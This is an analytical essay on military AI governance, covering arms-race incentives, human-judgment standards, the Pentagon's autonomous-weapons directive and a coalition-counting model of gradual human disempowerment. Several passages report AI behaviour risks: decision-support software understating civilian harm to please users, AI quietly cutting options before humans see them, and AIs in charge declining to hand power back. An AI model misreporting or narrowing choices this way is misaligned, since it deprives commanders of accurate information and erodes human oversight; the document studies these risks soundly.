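A government may know these dangers and still hurry because it expects its rivals to be careless. Morgan and colleagues call the result a "race to the bottom", in which states rush AI into service without proper precautions and all become less secure. Military buyers could contribute to this race by choosing weapons mainly for speed, since designers might sacrifice safeguards to achieve it.

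Boudreaux (2019), in *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?*, took up the opposite worry, that the United States might be too careful. He compared this supposed ethics gap with the Cold War "missile gap," a feared Soviet lead that proved illusory. He could see why people believed in it. Google had left Project Maven after its employees objected, and China was using AI in ways that Americans might consider unethical, such as in its planned social credit system. The US military also had stricter and more open rules than its rivals.

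Boudreaux divided the risks into the same ethical, operational and strategic categories as the Air Force report. He argued that China and Russia might interpret the ethical risks differently but had good reason to care about the operational and strategic ones. Weapons that they could not control, or that spread to other groups, might threaten their own regimes. The United States could therefore work with them on shared dangers, for example by agreeing on testing standards or being more open about weapons reviews.

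Boudreaux also thought the remaining differences could be a strength, because ethical conduct could win public support, attract technology companies and skilled staff, and strengthen alliances. The Google case supports this view better than it supports the fear of a gap, since the Pentagon lost a contractor because the company's employees objected on ethical grounds. Boudreaux did not estimate how large these advantages were. They were not his only reason, since he also believed the humanitarian values behind the ethical concerns mattered in themselves.

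Shared risks give rivals something to negotiate about, but don't guarantee that they will slow down. A government can want reliable weapons and still field unreliable ones if it fears falling behind. Morgan and colleagues agree that China and Russia care about losing control, perhaps even more than other countries do, and they recommend talks. But they also insist that the United States stay at the forefront of military AI, with precautions, and that its forces be able to match an enemy that uses fully autonomous weapons. If China and Russia followed the same rule, one country's first use of such weapons, or a mistaken report of it, could lead all three to abandon human control.

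A treaty could in principle break this cycle, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that no one could verify limits on military AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not computer code, and a determined government could disguise a program's purpose from inspectors. Boudreaux's proposals are more modest and would not need such inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a similar step, an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. Sharing this information might help two governments recognise an accident before they retaliated, but it would not stop either from deploying an unsafe system.

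## What counts as human judgment over the use of force, and can its loss be measured?

A common answer to the dangers of military AI is to keep a human in the loop, and Morgan and colleagues see value in it. A person who must approve each attack can check that it is lawful and answer for it afterwards. The operator also provides an extra safeguard, because people tend to make different mistakes from machines and can't be hacked the way computers can.

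Still, they consider the concept incomplete. It is often unclear where the loop begins and ends. Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles an area for hours and attacks several targets on its own. Because the commander approved the launch, he or she might count as being in the loop for every strike. The concept also focuses on the attack itself, although engineers and lawyers can prevent many errors earlier, when they test and review a weapon.

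The term "human in the loop" is least useful for decision support systems, because whoever receives the advice makes the formal decision and so is in the loop by definition. In the compound scenario, a commander who spent an hour questioning the evidence and one who approved the strike in ten seconds would both qualify.

### Control or judgment?

Diplomats and campaigners have tried to describe the human role more precisely. Many campaigners favour meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep substantive control over weapons and attacks. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes that applies this standard throughout a weapon's life, requiring people to exercise control when they design the weapon and train its users, during attacks, and afterwards by holding someone accountable.

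Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. At UN talks in 2016, American diplomats objected that the alternative standard, meaningful human control, was subjective and hard to understand. They said the US standard covered the development and use of a weapon, not only the decision to attack. In 2018 they added that the aim of human judgment was to help carry out what commanders and operators intend, and that a more autonomous weapon might sometimes do this better.

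The objection about subjectivity applies to both standards. Morgan and colleagues call appropriate human judgment "somewhat nebulous" and want a clearer definition of "appropriate". Roff and Moyes's version of meaningful human control also covers the weapon's whole life, so the standards do not differ there either. The clearer difference is the American emphasis on intent. Suppose the commander allows the circling drone to attack any radar within a ten-kilometre square until nightfall, and it destroys only enemy radars. The drone has done what the commander intended, which could well satisfy the American standard. A supporter of meaningful human control could still object that nobody decided on the individual attacks.

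Whether a strike matches the commander's intent is a poor test of decision-support software, because the software helps form that intent. If the system wrongly reports that the people in a compound are enemy leaders, the commander will intend to kill them, and the strike may carry out that intention exactly.

Whichever phrase governments choose, Morgan and colleagues think designers need to settle six practical matters:

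- how long the system may operate without human direction
- how far it may travel
- which tasks it may perform
- how reliable and predictable it must be
- what operators can find out about its decisions
- how quickly they can intervene

They want humans to be able to intervene fastest in systems that use lethal force offensively near civilians. Engineers can test a weapon against limits like these more easily than against the word "meaningful" or "appropriate". But limits on time and distance suit a drone better than a program that ranks targets. For the compound software, reliability and information matter most, since the commander needs to learn within a reasonable time how the software reached its recommendation. They admit that building systems this transparent is a serious challenge.

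By 2018 governments at the UN were moving towards agreement that the law of armed conflict requires some human involvement, but Morgan and colleagues thought a treaty unlikely soon because most major military powers did not want new constraints. A significant number of other countries supported a binding ban. China also proposed a ban, but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not have constrained China's own programmes. Morgan and colleagues thought a political declaration might be a useful step, although governments can abandon one as easily as they make it. Rules for autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover software that only recommends targets.

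### What the Pentagon's directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Unless a weapon is exempt, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.

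The directive also turns several of the six criteria into rules. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them what the system is doing.

All of this applies only to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the Pentagon has therefore left out software that now shapes decisions to kill. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it preserves human judgment, when in their view it narrows the options before a person gets involved.

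They give the example of a system that ranks targets and suggests how to attack each one. A target prepares to move, so an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The commander, advised by a military lawyer, can weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape. This is a real judgment, but it depends on the system's estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system might understate civilian harm because it produces the answers its users want.

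They propose adding rules for decision support to the directive. One person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The military would also keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. Naming an accountable person would be fairly easy, but carefully reviewing every target would be difficult at the pace of the Iran campaign. Records would help an inquiry reconstruct what the commander saw, if the written reasoning matched how the system reached its answer.

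*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. This could bring the software under the directive's requirements for testing and approval, but officials would then have to decide which programs count as weapon systems, since the same software might also help forces find their own troops or plan a rescue. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal avoids some of the difficulty of classifying software, because the Pentagon could regulate it without calling it a weapon.

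The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what protections would come with any change that shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force. He was particularly concerned about unintended harm to Americans and their allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

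Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March. The company had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Like the directive, a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows AI to advise on targets, and Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven system used in Iran.

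### Counting who can decide

An organisation might follow all of these rules and still gradually hand its decisions to AI. Moon and Boudreaux built their 2026 model to track that kind of change. The model is part of a wider debate about gradual disempowerment, an idea that Jan Kulveit and five co-authors developed in a 2025 paper. *Human empowerment in an AI society* explains that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI conquering them. They might hand over tasks until the economy, the state and culture relied less on human participation and drifted away from human interests.

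Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study how this could affect decisions that people make together. A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree, and it is minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves. Their model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are humans or AIs.

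In an invented example, not from their report, five officers approve targets by majority vote. A decision takes three votes, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three officers, all of them entirely human.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If automation removes two of five officers, any two of the remaining three form a majority. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten possible three-member majorities, but only one is all human. Six contain two officers and one AI, and three contain one officer and both AIs.

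In agenda control, AI shapes which options decision-makers see. Suppose all five officers keep their seats, but an AI cuts ten possible plans to three before they vote. The voting looks the same as before, but the officers can no longer choose the other seven plans.

| Targeting board (illustrative) | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officers | 10 | 3 | 10 |
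| Two officers removed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two officers replaced by AI | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five officers, AI cuts ten plans to three | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The change can be larger than the numbers indicate. If the two AI members were copies of one model and always voted together, they would need only one officer's vote to prevail, and the officers would have to be unanimous to outvote them.

Agenda control is harder to detect because the result depends on which options an auditor counts. Ten plans give officers 45 possible choices between two plans, while a shortlist of three gives them only three. An auditor who knew about all ten plans would see that the officers had lost 42 of those choices, but one who saw only the shortlist would find nothing wrong. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux called agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options that AI had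 excluded.

An earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), describes a similar effect in a simple simulation. An AI suggested actions to a person and slightly changed their value. Although the AI was meant to serve the person's intentions, it tended to remove every option except the one most likely to win approval. The paper proposes making AI systems estimate how their choices would affect people's future agency, and penalising choices that reduce it.

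Human staff also narrow a commander's options, and no commander has time to consider all of them. But a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why. Learning this from software would require a record of the rejected plans and someone with time to read it.

### Is a chain of command already the end state?

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Read literally, this already describes many military decisions, and an ordinary chain of command could match it without any AI. If one officer has the authority to decide, that officer is the only minimal coalition. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, calls the only member of a decisive coalition a dictator.

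A system where one person decides everything has only one minimal coalition, and so does a board whose five members must all agree. The coalition's size distinguishes these two cases, but only its composition distinguishes an officer who decides alone from an AI that does the same. Composition therefore seems to be the most important measure in military uses of the model. For a whole society, the other measures may matter more, because power moving from many groups to one could be worrying even if that group were human.

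A single decisive coalition does not make the loss permanent either, since a superior can replace the officer. In the interview, Boudreaux gave other reasons people might not recover control. AIs in charge would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complicated. Counting coalitions cannot show whether he is right, because that depends on facts about skills and institutions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise they would need.

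The model also needs to account for people who take part but always defer. If two officers on the five-member board with no AI members always accept the software's recommendation, that recommendation starts with two votes and needs only one more, just as if AI held two seats. All ten minimal coalitions still count as human, but only one consists entirely of officers who decide for themselves. The problem is worse in a chain of command where the one officer who decides always follows the software, because the coalition is entirely human but the software determines every decision.

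### Warning signs and minimum participation

Detecting a loss of human judgment requires evidence of how people behave as well as what formal authority they have. Boudreaux would look at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. He cares most about how these change over time.

Override rates are easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful officer who rejects those 50 and a careless one who rejects 50 at random both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the careless one catches only two or three of the errors on average. The rate may also fall because the software has improved. An army could learn more by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many its officers catch.

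Boudreaux sets out his ideas before asking an AI anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Another test would have commanders do the same, recording a first judgment before they see a recommendation. An auditor could then check how often the advice changed their minds and whether it improved their decisions. Kahn and colleagues used much the same method with the West Point cadets, but commanders would not always have time for it in combat.

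Growth in a system's scope may be easier to see. Project Maven began with software to process drone video, and by 2026 the system that inherited its name was ranking targets in Iran. An organisation that reviewed only the latest addition might miss how much authority the software had been given in total.

In June 2026 Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks. An agency audit would have to examine the organisation as well as the model, because one headquarters could use the same software for information while another in effect let it make the decisions.

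For military uses, Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum level of human participation in decisive coalitions, based on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. On the board with two AI members, a minimum of one human would change nothing, because every majority already includes an officer. A minimum of two would stop the AIs from approving a strike with the support of a single officer. But officers who always agreed with the AI would satisfy any minimum, so the rule would work only if officers also had the time, information and authority to refuse.

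A missile defence crew with two seconds to respond could not meet such a standard for each shot. Its officers would have to exercise judgment earlier, by deciding when the automatic mode may run and what it may attack. Morgan and colleagues describe a 2018 British proposal that similarly spreads human control across stages, from national policy and weapon design to damage assessment after an attack.
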